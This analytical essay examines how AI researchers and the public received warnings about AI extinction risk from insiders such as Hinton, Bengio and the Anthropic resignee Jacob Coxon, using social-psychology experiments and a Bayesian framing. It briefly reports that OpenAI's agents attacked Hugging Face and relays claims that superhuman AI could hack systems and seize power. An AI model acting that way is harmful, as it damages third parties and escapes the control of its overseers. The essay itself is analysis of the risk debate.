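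Hinton replied to Ng on X, in a post quoted by Business Insider: "A datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory is that I left Google". This is a good answer to the charge of lying, at least in his own case, because he had no need to resign if he wanted to protect Google's business.

It is a weaker answer to LeCun, who didn't accuse Hinton of lying. LeCun told him that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key". An honest warning can still benefit a company that wants fewer competitors, but that doesn't make the warning false. LeCun's point is therefore about which laws to pass, not how large the danger is.

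Bengio accepted part of it. He said that governments should listen to independent voices as well as to technology companies, and he ranked concentration of power as the second most serious problem, after existential risk.

LeCun was still making the charge in 2026. *Está delirando*, a report in Argentina's El Destape, says he worries less about extinction than about large firms shaping the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. But he also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be true, since the same message might win over legislators and frighten customers. Still, the worse the warnings are for business, the less likely companies are to be issuing them for profit.

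Arguments about motive also apply to the critics. LeCun worked for Meta when he praised it as the one big company that published its models and wasn't lying about existential risk. Hinton later questioned the motives of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, by suggesting that Nvidia gains from rapid AI development.

### Remarks about the men themselves

Very little of this derogates Hinton or Bengio. LeCun said they were accidentally helping the wrong people, which questions their political judgement but not their honesty. Ng didn't name anyone when he spoke of lying. Bengio, an ally of Hinton, attributed their difference to temperament, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person".

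In May 2023 Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially when the company removed Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models. Mitchell, whom Google also forced out, said it was "a privilege" that Hinton could skip over harms already affecting marginalised people and worry about something further off.

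Mitchell's complaint has some marks of a black sheep reaction. It concerns Hinton's character, and it depends on the fact that he was an insider, because nobody would blame a philosopher for failing to defend Gebru at Google. But the norm Mitchell thinks he broke is supporting colleagues who speak up, and she would have preferred him to dissent sooner and about different things.

Most doubts about whether the two men are still up to date have come from people outside this circle. A forum post, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, argues that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know less about the details of modern systems than the researchers now building them. It identifies only one major paper from the previous five years with any of the three as an author. It still recommends giving their opinions more weight than most, because they backed neural networks when few others did. The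 doubt applies equally to LeCun, so it doesn't favour his side of the argument.

Huang was blunter on a podcast in October 2026, where he said of Hinton's 10% figure that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). He also said that he liked Hinton but hated his predictions, and that they had all turned out wrong. Hinton replied that he was not predicting a particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang sells chips and does not do machine learning research, so his remarks are weak evidence of how a profession treats its own members.

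None of these critics said that Hinton or Bengio had stopped being a real machine learning researcher. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whose work on translation helped lead to today's language models, came closest to explaining why. In a 2023 VentureBeat interview, he described their warnings as the ordinary dissent that scientific communities always have. He objected to the "hero scientist" treatment they got from journalists and from the organisers of open letters, who put their names at the top. He also complained that people sign such letters too lightly, presumably including Hinton and Bengio. He said he keeps his own view of AI risk to himself because he is only one person and his authority is "not well-calibrated".

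Cho's reticence seems to reflect a norm that other researchers have hinted at, which is not to make claims that go beyond the evidence. He applies it more strictly to himself than to his seniors.

### How do outsiders fare?

Polite treatment of Hinton is compatible with the black sheep effect, because colleagues might be even politer to an outsider. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California, are the natural comparison, since neither made his name by building AI systems. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should prevent anyone from building it.

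Few machine learning researchers outside AI safety seem to have reviewed the book, so the comparison rests on less direct evidence. During an argument on Twitter in April 2023, LeCun told Yudkowsky that his scaremongering was already hurting people. Six months later, he told Hinton and Bengio that they were inadvertently helping the wrong side. He accused all three of doing harm, but he was harsher toward Yudkowsky.

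Yudkowsky had also made a more extreme claim, that disaster is close to certain if anyone builds such a system. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Hinton sees the difference too, and once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. A note in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, objects that this would be "an insane degree of confidence". A researcher who is harsher on Yudkowsky may be reacting to his claim rather than to his being an outsider.

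Yudkowsky and Soares rely a good deal on insiders. One If Anyone Builds It page collects warnings from Hinton, Bengio and about ten others, most of them AI researchers. Another, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, argues that disagreement among the Turing Award winners is alarming. It says that physicists on the Manhattan Project agreed nuclear war could be catastrophic, whereas AI researchers can't agree on how dangerous their own machines are, and it takes this as a sign of an immature field. The disagreement is a reason to distrust confident reassurance, but it also weakens confident predictions of doom.

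A small survey asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. They gave their highest ratings to essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and their lowest to a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher. In comments, some asked to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches.

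However, Carlsmith's main subject is extinction, which Steinhardt says little about in his essays. A talk by someone who wasn't an AI researcher also did well. An experimenter could settle the matter by giving researchers one text and telling half of them that a colleague wrote it and half that a philosopher did.

It also helps to compare what the same critic has said about different people, since some critics are rude about everyone.

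| Critic | On Hinton and Bengio | On others who warn |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | They are "inadvertently helping" companies that want to close off research | Dario Amodei of Anthropic is "deluded" and "crazy", and effective altruism is "super toxic" |
| Cho | "Immense respect", with a dislike of hero worship | Effective altruists are loud but "a fringe group" |
| Ng | Named neither of them when he spoke of lying | Big technology companies are "lying" about some risks |

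All three are milder about Hinton and Bengio. This fits the intergroup sensitivity effect more easily than the black sheep effect. But companies and philanthropic movements have money and political influence, which give critics other reasons to attack them. Effective altruism also includes many machine learning researchers, so it isn't a clear example of an out-group.

Amodei is the hardest case to classify. He led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so if LeCun regards him as a fellow researcher, calling him "deluded" could be an example of the black sheep effect. But LeCun's stated reasons suggest a different explanation. He tied Amodei to effective altruism, whose followers in AI companies he accused of "paranoia", and blamed him for frightening the public. Amodei also leads a company built on language models, which LeCun considers a dead end. On this evidence, LeCun treats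 warners worst when he sees them as part of a rival camp.

### Does past service buy tolerance?

The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that members of a group build up "idiosyncrasy credit" by being useful to the group and following its norms, and spend it when they do something the group disapproves of. Members can deviate and keep their standing until their credit runs out, after which they face rejection.

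In an experiment Hollander published in 1960, groups of engineering students solved problems with a confederate who was nearly always right but sometimes broke the agreed procedure. He had more influence when he followed the procedure at first and broke it later than when he broke it from the start. A researcher with forty years of celebrated work should therefore get a better hearing for an unwelcome opinion than one who begins his career with such an opinion.

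This can be reconciled with the finding by Pinto and others that groups judge full members more harshly than newcomers for the same deviance. Groups may excuse newcomers for their inexperience and eminent members for the credit they have earned, while ordinary full members have no such excuse and only a little credit. Colleagues would then treat mid-career researchers most harshly. This is a guess, because no experiment described here compared all three kinds of member.

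Credit should also run out if a person keeps using it, and Hinton has used his freely. In a documentary, he says his reputation makes him a spokesman and he feels a duty to use it, according to a Romanian report, Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. He told the Guardian in November 2026 that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but care more about money. He has also publicly supported Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September.

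Yet his colleagues' tone has not obviously hardened. In 2023 LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about people who disagree and are still good friends. When LeCun called Amodei crazy in October 2026, Forlini reported no comparable insult to Hinton or Bengio. Perhaps their standing is so high that three years of warnings have not used it up. The warnings may also do less damage to their standing now, because events and other scientists have made such warnings less unusual.

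Friendship is a simpler explanation for their kindness. LeCun began his career as a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. Bengio supervised Cho. Hinton has invested in Cohere, which Gomez runs, and Ng went to the party for Hinton's retirement from Google. These men had personal reasons to be kind. Mitchell, who had left Google on bad terms, was much less gentle.

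Both men were also unusually secure in their careers. Hinton was past retirement age and had sold a company, and Bengio had a professorship and no corporate employer, so a reviewer, manager or hiring committee could do little to either of them. Colleagues who thought badly of them had little to gain by saying so to a journalist, so the published record doesn't show how many there were.

### Honours, money and influence

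Neither Hinton nor Bengio has visibly lost professional standing. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and all three pioneers received the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Bengio is the most-cited computer scientist in the world, and The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* argues that his credentials make him hard to dismiss as an uninformed alarmist.

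These honours reward work that the men did long before they warned anyone. LeCun shared the engineering prize while rejecting their warnings, which suggests that the judges were indifferent to the dispute. Citations are no better a measure, because researchers who use a method must cite it whatever they think of its inventor's politics. A fairer test would compare how often colleagues cite the papers on AI risk that Bengio has written since 2023 with how often they cite similar papers by less famous people.

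Bengio's warnings have also brought him influence outside the profession. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the British government commissioned after its 2023 AI summit. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors. Because these opportunities came from governments and philanthropists, they don't show whether he gained or lost esteem within the profession.

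It's hard to find researchers who say either man changed their minds. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions a friend of its author who had rejected the arguments about AI risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023. The author thinks the friend changed his view too much because of one expert, since nobody has a track record of predicting what superhuman AI would do.

Surveys suggest that opinion in the profession as a whole changed little. In 2022, before Hinton left Google, 48% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey of 738 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In the December 2024 survey, 51% did. The questions differed slightly, and sampling error alone could produce a three-point gap. Hinton and Bengio may have made such fears easier to admit in public, but about half of respondents already had them in 2022.

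## What happened to laboratory employees who warned in public?

Hinton and Bengio were famous and financially secure when they spoke. Most people who build advanced AI systems are employees, and their companies can fire them or sue them for breach of contract. The best-documented case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Several colleagues at Anthropic and other AI companies publicly backed him, and the harshest remarks came from people outside those companies.

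### What Coxon said and what it cost him

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, not to work on safety, where colleagues expect people to worry.

He gave his reasons in seven posts on X, and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of them. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there first. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought a temporary ban on improving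 AI's capabilities might be necessary.

Coxon addressed other researchers as well as the public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he urged researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down.

His accusation was milder than it sounded. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would make the company cut corners later.

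He also told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he kept none of them. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Nobody has published the value of what he gave up, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), the listing made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires.

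### Colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, judging by the time codes in the posts' addresses. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that staff really did believe AI could kill all humans. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

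But Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best and that its current models posed little risk. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not agree that the company was irresponsible.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, came closer to agreeing with the accusation. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that companies kept building partly because of commercial pressure, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees were more worried, and made clear that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a third safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

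Zeteo lists five more current employees who spoke up: Anna Wang and Drake Thomas at Anthropic, Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind. Kirsch seemed to expect consequences, since he wrote about getting "into (more) trouble". Together with Hubinger, Marks and Benton, that makes eight, five of them at Anthropic.

Support also came from people who had warned about AI for years. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Eliezer Yudkowsky wished people a happy "Coxon Day", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Subjective group dynamics would predict Yudkowsky's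 warmth, because the theory holds that people think well of an outsider who supports their own group's norm, and a pretraining researcher is an outsider to people who want AI companies to stop.

### Did he name a mechanism?

Many critics complained that Coxon never explained how AI would kill everyone. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, put this complaint most precisely. He used a standard formula from risk analysis,

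R = H × E × V,

where R is the risk, H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. If E is every human life from some date onwards, it is enormous. But Benthall objected that "AI" is too vague a term to identify a hazard, so nobody can sensibly estimate H.

Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction could mean that uncontrolled superintelligence is certain to exist and has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, or that it has a one in ten chance of existing and would certainly kill everyone. The first case calls for defences against the system, and the second calls for not building it.

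Benthall also mocked Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", asking what could be as bad as extinction. But surveys of AI researchers use similar words to include a permanent loss of human power, which some people would consider about as bad.

Coxon did describe part of how AI could kill everyone. In his account, companies will use AI to build better AI, which will produce superhuman systems before anyone understands how they think. These systems, he said, will be able to hack anything and acquire money and power. In November he told the news agency AFP that using AI to build AI could fit decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He did not explain how a powerful system that nobody controls would then kill everyone.

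Other critics disputed the steps he did describe. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that AI will speed up AI research much less than Coxon expects. Models are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but weak at others that research needs, such as intuition and creativity. People must still decide how to divide computing power and staff between projects. If Lambert is right, people will have more time to notice problems, though a slower process could still end badly.

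The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would soon be able to do. But he called Coxon's account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. He also complained that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the areas they expect it to come from.

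Journalists wanted evidence of wrongdoing. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon shared no emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring a warning. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

This is true, but Coxon had signed a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic and has said he will keep to it. Outsiders have no internal documents to publish, and an insider who keeps such an agreement can't publish the ones he has seen. Critics can then complain that the insider must know more than he is telling.

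### Contempt for the man and for his workplace

Some critics attacked Coxon himself. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called his claim "absolutely preposterous" and wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and Bremmer ignored his years at OpenAI. Lambert says that many factions in AI scapegoated Coxon over personal matters and details of his X account.

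These remarks are derogatory, but they don't fit the black sheep effect well. Bremmer doesn't build AI systems, so Coxon was never a member of his group. Hamiel blamed Coxon's opinion on the company where Coxon worked. In the German experiments on blame described earlier, people more readily blamed a wrongdoer's culture when the wrongdoer came from another group. Hamiel seems to have treated Coxon as an outsider, typical of a strange company.

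Lambert's criticism was similar. He thought the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing, and said that people at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. But he didn't blame most of them, and he insisted that Coxon was acting "genuinely and with good intentions".

Coxon's colleagues at the leading laboratories mostly defended him in public, while researchers elsewhere saw him as someone from a different and rather odd community. The in-group in this case may therefore be the leading laboratories, not machine learning as a whole. If so, the black sheep effect wouldn't apply to how researchers elsewhere judged him.

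### Coxon after September

Coxon's reputation suffered most in November, over money. At Stanford University on 9 November, a professor asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares if he thought the company was endangering everyone. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he agreed the shares were "blood money" but said he liked money. He doubted that giving it away would change anything.

People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. The ridicule looks more like a charge of hypocrisy than a defence of the profession's norms, and the same people might have mocked a philosopher who owned OpenAI shares.

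He also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have done more good by staying and working on safety. He didn't rule out returning to a laboratory.

On 13 November he published a chart that Anthropic had shown to investors. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that he called it an important factor in his resignation. The chart showed a "compute multiplier", which measures how much less computing power a company needs to train the same model as its methods improve. A multiplier of 4 means the company needs a quarter of the computing power.

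The chart had a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step represents a tenfold increase and growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. Coxon said the curve showed "superexponential" progress, meaning that the growth rate was rising.

But the axis had no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points were placed using internal approximations and were only illustrative. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought this made the chart meaningless. Thariq, who had worked at Anthropic until October, answered that the footnote was ordinary legal language and that people should take the chart seriously. Coxon conceded that the chart didn't strictly imply an intelligence explosion from better software alone. He said he wished he could discuss the real figures but would respect his confidentiality agreement.

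The argument was about evidence, and neither Khattab nor Thariq is reported to have attacked Coxon personally. Two months after he resigned, at least some researchers still treated his claims as worth a technical answer.

On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters. He told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit and that only political action would slow the companies down.

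It is harder to say what became of his supporters. Companies rarely announce that they have reprimanded someone or passed him over for promotion, so a lack of news about Hubinger and Marks would prove little.

### Kokotajlo, "Right to Warn" and Sharma

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk than Coxon, because he was prepared to lose equity he had already earned. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that the company wasn't pursuing superintelligence responsibly.

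At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested equity. It also released most former employees from their promise to stay silent. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the equity he had been willing to lose.

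In June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

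The four signatories still employed at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory who gave his name while working at a leading laboratory. The anonymity suggests that current employees feared some penalty, but it does not show whether they expected it from managers or colleagues.

Kokotajlo later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. His public influence has clearly grown since he left, but that is little evidence of what his former colleagues think of him.

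Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He warned his team in a letter that "the world is in peril", and then published the letter. The experiments on outside audiences suggest that telling his colleagues first should have earned him a better reception.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked the letter as "extreme vagueposting" because it was hard to tell exactly what worried him. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software blog, paddo (2026) says the company's staff had usually met earlier resignations of this kind with silence. That silence is hard to interpret, because colleagues who ignore a letter may despise it, agree with it, or not know what to say about it.

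| Who warned | Audience | Cost | Colleagues' public reaction | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | The public, then AI companies through the letter | Risked vested equity, which OpenAI later promised not to take | Ten other current or former OpenAI staff signed the letter, six of them anonymously | Leads a forecasting group; standing among former colleagues unknown |
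| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | His team, then the public | Gave up a senior job; no loss of shares reported | Apparently little | Unknown |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The public and laboratory staff | Unvested Anthropic shares, then a pledge to donate the value of his OpenAI shares | Eight serving employees of three companies agreed with at least part of his warning | Wants to work for a non-profit; some public ridicule over money |

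### When more than a thousand employees warn together

In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. Some of Anthropic's co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

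A junior employee who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with some of the most senior people in the industry. He was probably not a deviant within his company, since it's hard to see which of its norms he would have broken.

The number of signatures matters less than who approved of signing. Saying something unusual makes a person a deviant only if others mind, so a thousand signatories can all be deviants if they belong to a much larger group that forbids what they did. Senior signatories matter because they help decide what the company forbids.

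The letter could still annoy academics who depend on open models. But asking for tools to slow AI down doesn't require a confident prediction of disaster, so the letter is less open than Coxon's posts to the complaint that researchers shouldn't claim more than their evidence supports.

Coxon went further than the letter in ways that could have made him a deviant even at Anthropic. He accused his employer by name, asked colleagues to reconsider their work and raised the possibility of a ban. His supporters mostly said that the danger is serious and the pace may be too fast, which the letter had already made safe to say, and few of them repeated his accusation.

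### Punishment by employers and contempt from colleagues

An employer can punish an employee without thinking less of him. If Coxon had published the real figures behind Anthropic's chart, the company could have sued him for breach of contract even if every manager admired his courage. Colleagues can also think less of someone without having the power to take away his job or shares.

Counting dismissals and lawsuits as signs of the black sheep effect would make it look much stronger than it is. Outsiders have no job at the company to lose and no confidentiality agreement to break, so insiders would always seem to be treated worse, even if colleagues thought equally well of both groups.

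Coxon's loss of his Anthropic shares was not a punishment, because anyone who left within six months would have lost them, whatever the reason. OpenAI's old terms did penalise criticism itself, by making silence a condition of keeping equity that people had already earned. But those terms show what the company's managers and lawyers wanted, not how its researchers felt.

OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that his memo to the board about weak security had also counted against him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. An employer that dislikes a warning can often find a rule that the employee has broken, so citing a legitimate rule doesn't prove that breaking it was the reason for the dismissal.

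Employers can also affect what colleagues say about a critic. If staff expect trouble for defending him, as Kirsch seems to have expected, some who admire him will keep quiet. Some who despise him may also keep quiet if the head of the company has publicly agreed with much of what he said, as Amodei did with Coxon.

### Why did Coxon's colleagues back him?

The norm may have changed between 2024 and 2026. In June 2024, employees still at OpenAI warned about AI only anonymously. By July 2026, hundreds of laboratory employees were willing to sign a public letter, and in September two people at OpenAI supported Coxon under their own names. Pachocki had also argued for a slower pace two days before Coxon resigned.

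Colleagues may instead have become more frightened while the norm stayed the same. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between Sharma's departure and Coxon's. Hubinger also said in his reply to Coxon that AI was starting to improve itself faster than Anthropic had expected. A person who thinks disaster is closer may speak out even if he still expects colleagues to disapprove. The public statements fit both explanations, and nobody asked staff in both 2024 and 2026 whether they thought such warnings were acceptable.

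According to paddo, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the reaction a "preference cascade", in which people express an opinion they already hold once they see others doing so. Lichtenberg suggests an "information cascade", in which people adopt an opinion because others seem to hold it. Mowshowitz's explanation is more plausible for laboratory staff, because surveys had already found that many AI researchers feared catastrophe, and Hubinger replied too soon to have been copying others.

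Another possibility is that Anthropic's own culture favoured Coxon, since saying that AI could kill everyone is hardly deviant among colleagues who already believe it. The company has long presented itself as the laboratory most concerned with safety, and five of the eight serving employees who backed him worked there.

Anthropic's culture can't be the whole explanation. Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier, apparently without a similar show of support, and three of Coxon's supporters worked elsewhere. The comparison with Sharma is imperfect, because his letter was vaguer and his post had roughly 1 million views in two days, while Coxon's had 169 million within five. Many more colleagues would have seen Coxon's post and felt a need to respond.

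Giving up his Anthropic shares could have made Coxon hard to accuse. Forlini thought it protected him from the charge of hoping to profit from the company's listing. But Ali (2026) reported Hubinger's support at 04:24 GMT on 9 September, before Axios published its interview about the shares. The sacrifice can't have prompted Hubinger's first reply unless he knew when Coxon had joined and worked out that he was giving up the shares.

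Despite his sacrifice, some people called Coxon's resignation a marketing ploy, and his OpenAI shares later gave critics a stronger reason to question his motives. Kokotajlo had risked more in 2024, yet his colleagues still at OpenAI did not support him under their own names. A visible sacrifice may have helped Coxon, but it doesn't seem to have been enough on its own.

Sympathisers may have been more likely to post, and this is the hardest explanation to rule out. Suppose 200 of a company's 2,000 employees agree with a colleague who resigns, and the other 1,800 disagree. If one in 20 of those who agree says so publicly, he gets ten supportive replies. If one in 600 of the others criticises him publicly, he gets three hostile ones. The replies then favour him by more than three to one, although nine in ten of his colleagues disagree with him.

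These numbers are invented, but the real ones could be just as lopsided. Attacking a former colleague in public looks unkind, and saying publicly that Anthropic's safety researchers are wrong about safety could embarrass the company shortly before its listing. Lambert, who knows people at the laboratories, says a substantial group there shares Coxon's views but isn't sure it is a majority.

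## Is a warning more convincing because an insider gives it?

A machine learning researcher's warning about AI may convince people more than a philosopher's, because few people expect researchers to speak against their own work. Experiments since the 1960s have found that speakers tend to be more persuasive when they say something people would not expect from their interests or background. But nobody seems to have tested this by showing machine learning researchers the same warning about AI attributed to different people.

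### Speaking against one's own interest

Testimony against interest is a statement that works to the speaker's disadvantage, which may make it easier to believe. In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read arguments from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, each arguing that prosecutors should have either more power or less. Both speakers were more persuasive when they argued against their own interest. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker prosecutors but a great deal when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the experiment to illustrate that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

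*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked for the reasons. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk ruin, or make gradual changes and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the overhaul. Some participants learned that he had past ties to either industry or environmental groups. Others learned that he was addressing either the company's workers or an audience of environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

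The lawyer was more persuasive when his past or his audience made his position surprising. When he had an environmentalist past, participants thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts (a "knowledge bias"). When he was speaking to environmentalists, participants suspected that he was telling his listeners what they wanted to hear (a "reporting bias"), and judged him insincere as well as wrong.

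Wood explains these results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If a speaker's background or audience would explain what he says, listeners discount the possibility that the facts led him to say it. If his background or audience should have pushed him the other way, listeners are more inclined to believe that the facts did.

Critics have accused AI company employees of both biases. Hamiel's claim that Coxon had absorbed the delusions of his workplace is a charge of knowledge bias. Critics who say that companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors or legislators are alleging reporting bias. Coxon's forfeited equity is a good answer only to the second charge. Giving up a fortune shows that a person means what he says, but people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

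An insider's job affects how surprising his warning is. Coxon worked on making models more capable and Hubinger works on controlling them, so Coxon's warning is more surprising and should do more to change a stranger's mind. By the same reasoning, a philosopher who had warned about AI for years and then said the danger was small would be more convincing than an engineer who had never worried about it.

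Wood also tested whether a surprising speaker keeps his advantage when he takes a position far from the hearer's own. This matters for AI because human extinction is an extreme prediction. She had 288 female students read interviews with a student called Jim about free speech and about restricting pornography on campus. Jim always disagreed with the reader about pornography, either moderately or strongly. When his view on pornography didn't fit his view on free speech, students thought he was less biased and more influenced by factual evidence. This was equally true of his moderate and extreme positions.

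It is less clear whether the surprising Jim changed more minds. The overall effect on opinions was only marginally significant, and neither the surprising nor the predictable Jim differed reliably from a Jim whose background the students didn't know. In one sentence of her results, Wood writes that students moved further towards the predictable Jim, but in her discussion she writes that they moved further towards the surprising one. The sentence in the results is probably a slip, because students who thought Jim unbiased changed their opinions more.

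Students remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position surprised them. Wood suggests that the students cared little about the topic and used his apparent lack of bias as a shortcut. But in an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken, on topics that mattered more to them, students remembered surprising speakers' arguments best.

Machine learning researchers care about AI and can assess technical arguments, so they may rely less on shortcuts such as who is speaking. In an experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), participants who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. The experiment tested likeability rather than credibility, but the result suggests that who gives a warning will matter less to the person's colleagues than to newspaper readers.

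### How much should a warning change an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer for an ideally rational hearer:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the risk is serious) / P(warning if it is not).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers in the table are invented, and in this example the hearer starts with a 5% probability that the risk is serious (odds of 1 to 19).

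| Who warns | Chance he warns if the risk is serious | Chance he warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Hearer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 21% |
| Outsider | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Insider whom the hearer suspects of hype or a grievance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 6% |

For the insider, multiplying the odds of 1 to 19 by 5 gives 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. The outsider is five times as likely as the insider to warn if the risk is serious, but he would probably warn almost as often if there were nothing to fear, so his warning is weak evidence.

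In the last row, the insider is as likely to warn of a real danger as before, but he loses his whole advantage solely because the hearer now thinks people like him often warn for other reasons. The hearer doesn't have to believe that this insider is lying. The experiments on criticism found a similar weakness, since insiders owed their advantage largely to the assumption that they meant well.

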